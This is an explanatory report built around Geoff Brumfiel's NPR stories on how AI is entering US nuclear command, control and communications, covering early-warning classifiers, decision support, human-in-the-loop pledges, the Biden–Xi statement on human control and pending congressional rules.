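# Geoff Brumfiel's NPR reporting and the question of AI in nuclear command and control

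## Brumfiel's reporting and the chain of command behind a nuclear launch

Geoff Brumfiel is a senior editor and correspondent on the science desk of NPR, the US public radio network. He edits science and space coverage and reports on science and national security, including nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. According to his author page at Michigan Public, a local station that carries NPR's stories, he was Washington correspondent for the journal *Nature* from 2002 to 2007, then a senior reporter in London until 2013. In 2013 he won an Association of British Science Writers award for his news reporting on the Fukushima nuclear accident.

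His two interests meet in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that the American version has 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, which is partly why AI has become a question now. The Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 (the Pentagon's periodic statements of nuclear policy) all stressed the need to modernize NC3, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates that upkeep and modernization will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

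Brumfiel has covered nuclear launch and military AI in separate stories. A search of NPR and its member stations found no story of his devoted entirely to AI in nuclear command, but five are relevant. Three are about nuclear weapons: a 2014 visit to a missile bunker, a 2021 explainer on the president's launch authority, and a 2025 story about a film. The other two, from 2023 and 2026, deal with AI in targeting and with the Pentagon's quarrel with an AI company. The opinions in these five stories are those of the people he quotes. His other recent nuclear stories cover different topics. KVCR's *Geoff Brumfiel* page lists stories from June 2026 on test reactors and on Russia's nuclear-powered Skyfall missile. Two of his colleagues discussed AI and the danger of war in interviews NPR aired in 2023, Scott Simon with the researcher Edward Geist and Steve Inskeep with the author Thom Shanker.

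### The film story

Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* opens on an ordinary day. Then a single nuclear missile appears on the screens, heading from somewhere in the Pacific toward the middle of the United States, and the country's leaders have less than half an hour to decide whether to order a massive counterstrike. Nobody knows who fired it. For *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)* (2025), a story of October 24 that Michigan Public carried, NPR asked people who study nuclear weapons how much of this was realistic. (Michigan Public's copy has no byline, but KUOW's *Geoff Brumfiel* page lists the story as his.)

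They liked the rooms better than the plot. Matthew Bunn of the Harvard Kennedy School said the real danger is escalation, meaning a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent, whether or not anyone intends it. A non-nuclear crisis can become a war, and the war can become nuclear. A surprise attack would probably involve many warheads and target the American ability to hit back. Bunn said no one in their right mind would fire a single missile at a big city out of nowhere.

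In the film, two interceptors from Fort Greely, Alaska, fail to stop the missile. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missile defense at Middlebury College, found that plausible, since a single interceptor has only a slightly better than even chance of a hit. But he thought current rules call for at least four shots. If each shot had an even chance of hitting, two interceptors would stop the missile 75 percent of the time and four would stop it about 94 percent of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is optimistic because a design flaw would affect all four interceptors. Lewis said today's defenses wouldn't work against a hundred or a thousand warheads.

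Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, called the sets "scarily authentic" and the White House situation room pitch perfect. Stephen Schwartz, an independent scholar of the nuclear command system, said the same of the "football", the satchel that a military officer carries wherever the president goes, and of the handbook inside it that lists preset strike options. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations thought real officials might well break the rules as the characters do, bringing their cell phones into a classified area because they have families. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wanted viewers to ask what could change now, with the last arms control treaty between the US and Russia due to expire within months.

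The biggest objection concerned the president's choice. In the film, the aide with the football recommends a forceful counterstrike. Lewis said a real president would probably be advised instead to ride out the attack, see what happens to Chicago, and let the national laboratories trace the nuclear material to a country. The US could still strike back afterward, and until it identified the attacker, it did not know whom to strike. "It made no sense to me," he said. Several of the experts also said the launch might have been a false alarm or spoofed in a cyberattack.

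None of the six mentions AI in the comments Brumfiel quotes. But those comments describe much of the process that any AI tool would have to fit into, and other published accounts describe the rest.

### From the sensors to the silos

The process starts with early warning. Infrared satellites in high orbits detect missile launches, ground radars track the missiles, and analysts judge whether they are an attack. The system relies on what the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This is meant to make it unlikely that the same glitch will affect both.

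Crews at two military bases then make a preliminary call on whether North America is under attack. The most detailed public account of this and the later steps comes from Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair wrote that the crews have to make such an assessment every day, often because of a civilian or military missile launch somewhere. He thought the job had become harder since the Cold War, when Moscow announced its launches in advance and the US knew Soviet testing habits well.

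If the event looks serious, Schwartz told NPR, the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, first convenes a Threat Assessment Conference among lower-level duty officers. If they validate the threat, the call becomes a Missile Attack Conference with more senior officials, and with the president if one of them asks for that. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to be on the line, but according to Blair, key advisers often could not be reached in time during exercises and real incidents in the decade before 2018. Sometimes none of them checked in, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the US military command responsible for nuclear forces. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences.

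The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Brumfiel explained this on January 8, 2021, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had asked the military about precautions against a nuclear order from President Trump in his last days in office. In *Pelosi Asks Military To Limit Trump's Nuclear Authority* (2021), which KVCR News carried, the Harvard professor Elaine Scarry said that the president does not have to check with anyone. Joshua Pollack of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explained that during the Cold War, a Soviet strike could have killed the president, so the order had to get out first. The system verifies that the caller is the president but does not check whether he is fit to give the order.

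Could anyone refuse? Pollack thought that in most imaginable cases senior Pentagon officials would be involved, and could decline to carry out an order they considered unlawful. But he also thought that a president could technically bypass them by using the preset options in the football. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate report on launch authority, expects that legal doubts would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. (Even the basic facts are a little uncertain from outside. Pollack believed that the football contains a phone; Blair wrote that it holds war plans and no communications gear.)

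Once the president has chosen, staff in the war room ask the president to prove their identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The staff have been listening to the conference and have already started drafting the launch order. This very short order contains the war plan, the start time, a code that unlocks the weapons, and another code that must match one in the crews' safes. Blair stressed that the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews. Strategic Command receives it at the same moment, so a general who wanted to stop the launch would almost certainly be too late.

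For NPR's *Welcome To The Nuclear Command Bunker* (2014), Brumfiel visited Foxtrot-01, a launch site near Dix, Nebraska, and met two officers at the end of the chain of command. Capt. Joseph Shannon and Lt. Raj Bansal were starting a 24-hour shift 60 feet underground, in charge of 10 Minuteman III missiles. Each missile appeared as a small rectangle on a computer screen. Bansal said that after eighty-odd shifts you lose sight of what the screen shows, and Shannon said there were "no emotional thoughts going into this". The Air Force told Brumfiel only that a launch takes minutes, because the exact time is classified. PBS reported from a training session that a launch takes four officers in two separate facilities. The National Park Service describes a similar rule at a historic Minuteman site, where the final command needed a second "vote" from another launch center or an airborne command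 post.

These safeguards at the bottom of the chain protect against a rogue crew but not against a mistaken warning at the top, because a crew with matching codes cannot know why the order came.

Most of the public timings come from Blair. The Congressional Research Service and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, have published others.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
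| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile in flight | The attacker | About 30 minutes from Russia, about 15 from a submarine near the US |
| First judgment: attack or not | Early-warning crews | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports (Blair) |
| Briefing | Head of Strategic Command | As little as 30 seconds (Blair) |
| Decision | President | 6 minutes or less (Blair); under 10, including the briefing (Congressional Research Service) |
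| Proof of identity, then the order | Pentagon war room | A few seconds, then a couple of minutes (Blair) |
| Launch from silos | Underground crews | Under 5 minutes after the president's order (Blair); 2 minutes for the launch process (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
| Launch from submarines | Submarine crews | About 15 minutes after the president's order (Blair); 12 minutes for the launch process (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |

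Blair's figures for a high-pressure case add up to about fourteen and a half minutes: three to assess, half a minute to brief, six to decide, and five to launch the silo missiles. This excludes the time satellites take to detect the enemy launch and officers take to get the president on the line. A missile from Russia would leave some time to spare, but one from a nearby submarine would leave essentially none.

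### Whether the president has to decide in those minutes

The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire before the attacking warheads land, and Lewis and Blair describe that choice quite differently. In the film story, Lewis said that US doctrine emphasizes a second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Dumbacher agrees. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*, she writes that current policy allows the president to ride out an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Waiting gives the president time to find out whether the warning was real.

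Blair thought this was true on paper but not in practice. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that at the operational level the military had never accepted riding out an attack and had built a system that pushes the president toward launching first. Insiders call this pressure "jamming". According to Blair, it was still part of nuclear exercises in 2018, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to find ways to allow more time for a decision.

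Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the size of the attack. Lewis was talking about one missile, which could not disarm the United States, so waiting would bring no military disadvantage. Blair was worried about hundreds of warheads aimed at the silos and the command system itself. A president who waited might lose the land-based missiles and perhaps the ability to give orders. Blair wanted to scrap the silo missiles and rely on submarines, which would survive. He was arguing for that reform, and his account of jamming is four years older than the 2022 policy that Dumbacher cites. But a policy that permits waiting does not by itself show what officers would advise if warning systems showed a large attack. The Congressional Research Service also reports that some analysts think a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

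### His reporting on military AI

Brumfiel's fullest account of AI in a military decision concerns targeting in Gaza, not nuclear weapons. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), published on December 14, 2023, describes the Gospel, a system that Israel's signals intelligence branch developed. Other AI programs gather and classify intelligence, and the Gospel then recommends a target to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass it to the forces. The Gospel is an example of decision support, which is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. It also has a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot complete the action until a person acts.

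The attraction is speed. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, estimated that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas the Gospel and its companion systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told NPR that the whole point was to decide faster than the opponent.

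Mimran also said that analysts under pressure from the speed would be more likely to accept the machine's recommendation, right or wrong, because that makes life easier. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, said that reviewers have less room to exercise judgment as the volume grows. Both statements are informed expectations rather than measurements. Brumfiel had no figures on how often analysts turned a recommendation down, and the Israeli military did not respond directly to NPR's questions.

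The story also reports a gap in the Gospel's training data. Blaise Misztal's group, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, studied the system's use in the 2021 Gaza conflict. It found that the system had plenty of examples of targets but few of what was not a target, because the Israeli military had not kept the candidates its analysts rejected. Misztal hoped the Israelis had since fixed this. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, was more pessimistic about the whole approach. She pointed to AI systems' high error rates and said that nobody could trace a bad recommendation back to a particular design choice, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

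Brumfiel's other AI story is about who sets the limits on military use of AI. On February 27, 2026, he and Shannon Bond reported that President Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. Their story, *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, traced the break to Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either way, but insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". Hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to supply its own models for classified networks,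 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two protections. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told NPR that contractors don't normally get to dictate how the military uses their products, and attributed the unusual public fight to the nature of AI. The story doesn't mention nuclear command, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States.

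## Where AI enters nuclear warning and decision-making, and what the Pentagon says

The US military automated parts of its nuclear warning system decades before Claude existed, so "AI in nuclear command" can refer to very different software. The oldest programs follow rules that engineers wrote. For example, a program raises an alert if a heat signature is strong enough and the track looks ballistic. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can look up the rule behind it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems because people can predict and verify their behavior.

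In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples and it finds the patterns itself. This often works better on messy signals, such as telling a missile from debris on radar. But usually no readable rule explains a particular answer, and the program can fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. Large language models, which are also a kind of machine learning, can summarize intelligence reports or draft options for a commander, but their output sometimes includes invented facts.

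One public account of AI in US nuclear forces comes from an unclassified workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists in February 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), several parts of those forces already use rule-based AI, and the military is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the military was considering generative models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because the workshop was unclassified, it could easily have missed secret programs, and it took place nearly two years ago.

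### Early warning

Software checks readings from the satellites, the radars and some aircraft, and generates an alert when a reading exceeds a preset threshold. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the rule requiring two independent kinds of sensor to agree applies at this step. Officers in command centers then check the alert against other sources before taking it further. All of this is in use, and most of it is old-fashioned automation.

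Machine learning is entering nuclear warning and decision-making in peripheral roles. Mishra and Reiner's most concrete example is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be in separate systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that Northrop Grumman was still developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi also discusses two ideas that are only proposals so far. Software could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.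 The second seems especially useful, since technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms.

The Pentagon is now shopping for something more ambitious. In DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation with a deadline of September 24, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software has to show its reasoning, its sources and a confidence score. It also has to produce displays for people and direct feeds for automated command systems, with alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". (A human on the loop supervises a machine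 and can step in, but the machine doesn't wait for them.)

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes this as a missile defense project, and the solicitation doesn't mention nuclear command. It is still relevant because most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. A tool the Pentagon buys to aim interceptors could end up informing a nuclear warning without anyone approving it for that use. Participants in the federation's workshop worried about this kind of spread.

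A classifier can go wrong in several ways. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 modernization, lists decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms created by cyberattacks. An enemy might also corrupt the training data. A more basic problem is that nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so a model can learn from missile tests, space launches and simulations but not from a real attack. DIU counts the ability to generate synthetic data in a bidder's favor. Agahi points out that software may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

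### How much a better alarm helps

Attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Then the share of alarms that are real is

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

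Over a million days (about 2,700 years), we would expect one attack and a thousand false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 0.1%. Software like Northrop's is meant to reduce false alarms. Cutting them tenfold would raise that share to about 1%, which is a real improvement, but 99 of every 100 alarms would still be false.

Adding a second kind of sensor would help far more. If radar had the same error rates as the infrared satellites and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so an alarm from both would be real about half the time. Requiring both to agree would also raise the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%, because either sensor could block the alarm.

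| Arrangement | Days with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| One sensor, false alarms cut tenfold | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 50% |
| The same two sensors, but 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms also fools the second | About 1 in 91,000 | About 8% |

The last row shows why independence matters so much, since a small amount of shared error wipes out most of the benefit. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD caused a false warning of a Soviet attack, an error that came through a computer rather than a sensor. AI that combines sensor data could create a similar weak point. If one model processes both the infrared and the radar data before a person sees either, a mistake in the model can look like two sensors agreeing.

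It matters a lot where the AI goes. If engineers used separate software to cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, and the errors stayed independent, an alarm from both sensors would be real about 99% of the time. Using a single model for both might give operators a clearer screen but make the alarms less trustworthy. Hays also demands that fusion software preserve the corroboration between independent sensors.

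The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the chance of attack, which no sensor measures. If a severe crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 for the day, an alarm from the original single sensor would be real about half the time instead of 0.1% of the time. This illustrates Agahi's point about context. It is also a reason to be careful with the confidence scores that DIU wants, because a score that looks precise may depend on someone's guess about how likely war is.

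### Decision support

Decision-support software combines the warning data with intelligence reports and the status of American forces to produce a picture of the situation or a set of options. Officers at Strategic Command check the result and brief the president.

Some of this already exists as automation in the older sense. Saltini and colleagues describe command-center software that presents options and their likely consequences, systems that automatically track which forces are ready, and programs that assemble the launch message once a human has decided.

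The newer tools are mostly plans. In October 2024 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes this speech and another from the following month, in which Cotton said that if a president asked how to carry out a course of action, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help sorting surveillance data and knowing the status of his own forces. He said Strategic Command did not have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, and never would.

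Saving a couple of hours of planning, as in Cotton's example, would help most in a slower crisis, where the president wants something that is not in the handbook of preset options. When missiles are already on the way, the president has about six minutes to choose from that handbook.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further, continuously generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence comes in. They say they inferred this from public documents because much of the system is secret.

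An officer can check an AI's count of ready bombers, but its prediction of how Moscow will react to a limited strike is much harder to check, and probably impossible to check in six minutes. Similarly, the federation's participants were fairly relaxed about outputs that people can validate without time pressure, and rated planning, targeting and decision support as higher risk. Good planning software would need a lot of accurate data about an adversary's forces, but some of what planners have is theory or biased information. The participants also wanted more psychological research on how the framing and arrangement of options affect the person choosing.

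Some workshop participants thought AI could give leaders longer to decide. Hays sees the same possibility, since clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people on the line. Other participants thought quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. No public test settles this, and there are other ways to gain time. Blair's proposal to scrap the silo missiles would reduce the pressure to launch quickly, and it requires no new software. The federation recommended comparing AI with alternatives like this before adopting it.

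There is little public evidence that language models are used in decision support. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway. They cite OpenAI's agreement to let cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia use its models, and Anthropic's classified work with the National Nuclear Security Administration. But those laboratories design and maintain weapons and don't run the warning system or brief the president, so these examples are weak evidence about NC3. The federation's participants thought language models might be adopted sooner in related work such as training, simulations and intelligence.

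### Communications and maintenance

Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, who was in charge of strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, made the most forceful public case for AI in the next NC3 system at an Air & Space Forces Association conference in 2025. He said the US would lose if it ignored the technology. His main example was a proposal for routing messages. He envisioned AI that would take in the condition of many communication links, some of which an enemy may have compromised, and identify the fastest and most secure path from the president to the forces.

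Neuman also said that a human has to stay in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and corrupted data might go unnoticed. But he wants AI to choose the route because a human operator could not work out which one is safe, and that operator could not really check the AI's choice either. Crews can still check the message itself by comparing its codes with the ones in their safes, so a routing error should not produce a valid false order.

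A routing tool could still delay or lose a real launch order. The present system guards against that through redundancy. According to Hays, the Pentagon sends a launch order at the same time over several kinds of radio and satellite link, including very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that can reach submerged submarines. Adding a routing tool to this system seems fairly safe, but replacing the system with a tool that picks a single best path would make the software's mistakes much more serious.

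Maintenance is the least controversial use. Programs learn from past equipment records which parts are likely to fail, and technicians inspect or replace them. Errors can cause unnecessary repairs or an unexpected breakdown, which is bad in a system that must always work, but there is normally time to catch the errors. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among existing uses. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force, on the same panel as Neuman, described it as something AI could do, so it is probably not yet routine throughout NC3. The federation's participants agreed that it carries little risk. They also noted that much of the US system is too old to run modern AI.

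### The human-in-the-loop pledge

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. The 2022 review did, and promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, "informing" extends this promise beyond the launch order to warning and decision support, although "critical" leaves room for argument about which steps count.

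The pledge outlasted the Biden administration. Cotton repeated the sentence in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on March 26, 2025. He added that AI would stay subordinate to human authority, and that the command needed data scientists to make full use of it. He also wrote that new digital engineering tools could help "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the adoption was still to come. At the 2025 conference, Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara told people worried about AI that the human making the decision would always be the president.

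In February 2026 a senior defense official told The Washington Post, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that it was still policy to have a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy under consideration would hand that decision to AI. The core of the pledge therefore still stood then, but the official mentioned only the decision, not the actions that inform it. That may just have been a short answer to a reporter's question, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon has kept the broader promise.

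### Claude and the hypothetical missile

The official's statement came during the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. The two sides disagree about what happened when they met in January 2026. According to a defense official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile heading for the United States. The official described the answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. An Anthropic spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

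There is no public record of the meeting, so readers can't reliably tell which account of Amodei's words is right. Both accounts concern shooting down a missile, not launching one, and neither covers what a language model would contribute to an interception that lasts minutes. Anthropic said the Pentagon had been using Claude to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare.

The question may have come up because Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons. An interceptor that fires without waiting for a person could count as one, even though its target is a missile. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier it had to consult during an attack. If Anthropic's account is right, it had already addressed that concern by permitting missile defense, and the remaining dispute was about other uses.

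### Rules and bills

A pledge to keep a human in the loop doesn't specify which tools are acceptable. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive is also about weapons, not programs that sort radar tracks or draft options.

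Jon Wolfsthal, the Federation of American Scientists' director of global risk, has complained that no standing guidance covers AI in NC3. The federation's workshop reached the same conclusion in 2025, and its participants knew of no metrics for judging a proposed use. By then, Congress had written into the defense act for fiscal 2025 the principle that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for positive human action to carry it out. This principle covers the execution of orders more specifically than the 2022 pledge does, but it gives no test for a warning classifier.

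Congress has since also required the Pentagon, in the act for fiscal 2026, to set up a senior committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. These rules cover the whole department and could eventually fill part of the gap Wolfsthal complained about, if someone applies them to NC3.

The most direct language is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which the committee finished on June 10, 2026. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For autonomous weapons and military AI more generally, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene and records of how systems select targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that these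 systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt it. The launch ban alone would still allow AI to classify a launch, draft the president's options or route the order, as long as a human makes the decision. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate text was still the committee's.

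## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control

The launch ban in the Senate committee's draft largely overlaps with a statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

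NPR's story about the meeting was by Asma Khalid, a White House correspondent, not Brumfiel. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), which New Hampshire Public Radio carried, opens with the statement on human control of nuclear weapons and then covers export controls and trade.

China published two accounts the next day. The first was its main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

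| Topic | White House | China's main readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
| Addressing the risks of AI and making it safer | Included | Missing | Included |
| Care in developing military AI | Included | Missing | Included |

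So China's main readout left out the general warnings about AI, and the spokesperson put them back. The nuclear clause is in all three accounts in the same words. (All three are English texts, so the switch between "affirmed" and "stressed" may be a translator's choice.)

The sentence appears in each government's own summary of a conversation, not in a treaty. None of the accounts defines "human control" or "decision", or provides for inspections or any other way to check compliance. The sentence comes in a passage about AI but doesn't mention AI, so, read literally, it would also rule out an automatic launch system running on rules that engineers wrote in the 1970s.

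### How the sentence came about

In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation, two former officials described how the statement came about. Pranay Vaddi was the senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council. Chris McGuire worked on AI at the White House and previously for the National Security Commission on AI. Both have some interest in making the statement look good, but their claims for it are fairly modest.

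In 2021 the commission recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. That summer McGuire suggested the government say publicly that it wouldn't use AI for such decisions. He remembers Defense Department staff finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would do that. A version of it went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and McGuire thinks it got in almost because the department had more important things to deal with.

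The administration then tried to get a similar statement from China. Vaddi says this took a couple of years, while *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes "a year of grinding diplomacy". McGuire says the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

In September 2024, two months before Lima, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced a broader text, the non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024). This is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons but not about all the actions surrounding it, because the blueprint covered military AI in general and China may have objected to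 something else in it.

Vaddi said he wouldn't call the Lima statement an agreement. He said that in the history of US-China arms control, getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win, and that it at least shows both countries have the same intent. He thinks the hard part is turning the sentence into something real. That would require each country to understand how the other is building AI into its military, which is a well-kept secret.

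### What the sentence covers

McGuire complained that people misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3", which he called profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout the system, especially in early warning, with a human making the decision to use the weapons. The Lima sentence is compatible with that position.

Suppose a program classifies an infrared flash as a missile heading for Chicago. A second program ranks the strike options, and the president picks the top one within six minutes. The Lima statement allows this because a person made the decision, even if the first program was wrong and the president had no way to know. The broader American pledge of 2022 would plausibly require a person between the first program and the president.

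It is also unclear how many decisions the sentence covers. Vaddi imagined a president approving "option 1A" for destroying China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and hit their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way today, and he was thinking about 30 years ahead. But a government could argue that the president had made "the decision" and that everything afterward was execution. McGuire was firm only about the first use of a nuclear weapon. He expected people to delegate decisions once a nuclear war had started, and he thought AI might even make some of the later ones about nuclear use. Vaddi pointed out that Congress has gone further than the Lima sentence by requiring positive human action to carry out an order, which might put a theater commander in the loop as well as the president.

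"Control" is vague too. It could mean, at its strictest, that nothing launches until a person orders it or, at its loosest, that a machine can launch unless a supervisor stops it in time. The readouts don't exclude the loose reading, though most readers would probably reject it.

The sentence does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Vaddi described a non-nuclear drone that loiters near a mobile missile launcher in a forest and strikes as soon as the order comes. He sees this as an advantage because the US would no longer have to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target. But the attack would still destroy part of the other side's nuclear deterrent. An AI could select the launcher and even start the attack without anyone breaking the Lima promise, since the weapon wouldn't be nuclear.

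### Britain, France and Russia

Britain and France adopted versions of the American pledge in 2022. They promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Like the American wording, this covers at least some of the warning and planning that come before a launch order. China's public commitment in Lima is narrower than all three pledges.

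Russia inherited Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. McGuire said that Russia is the only country with an automated decision system, and that it has one because its leaders don't trust their people to use the weapons when ordered. This is a former American official's theory of Russian motives, and public accounts differ on how much Perimeter leaves to human officers. But at least one of Russia's reasons to automate is weaker for the US, since McGuire is confident that American crews would follow an order and that there are enough backups if Washington is destroyed.

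### The vote at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, not just of the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems won't independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

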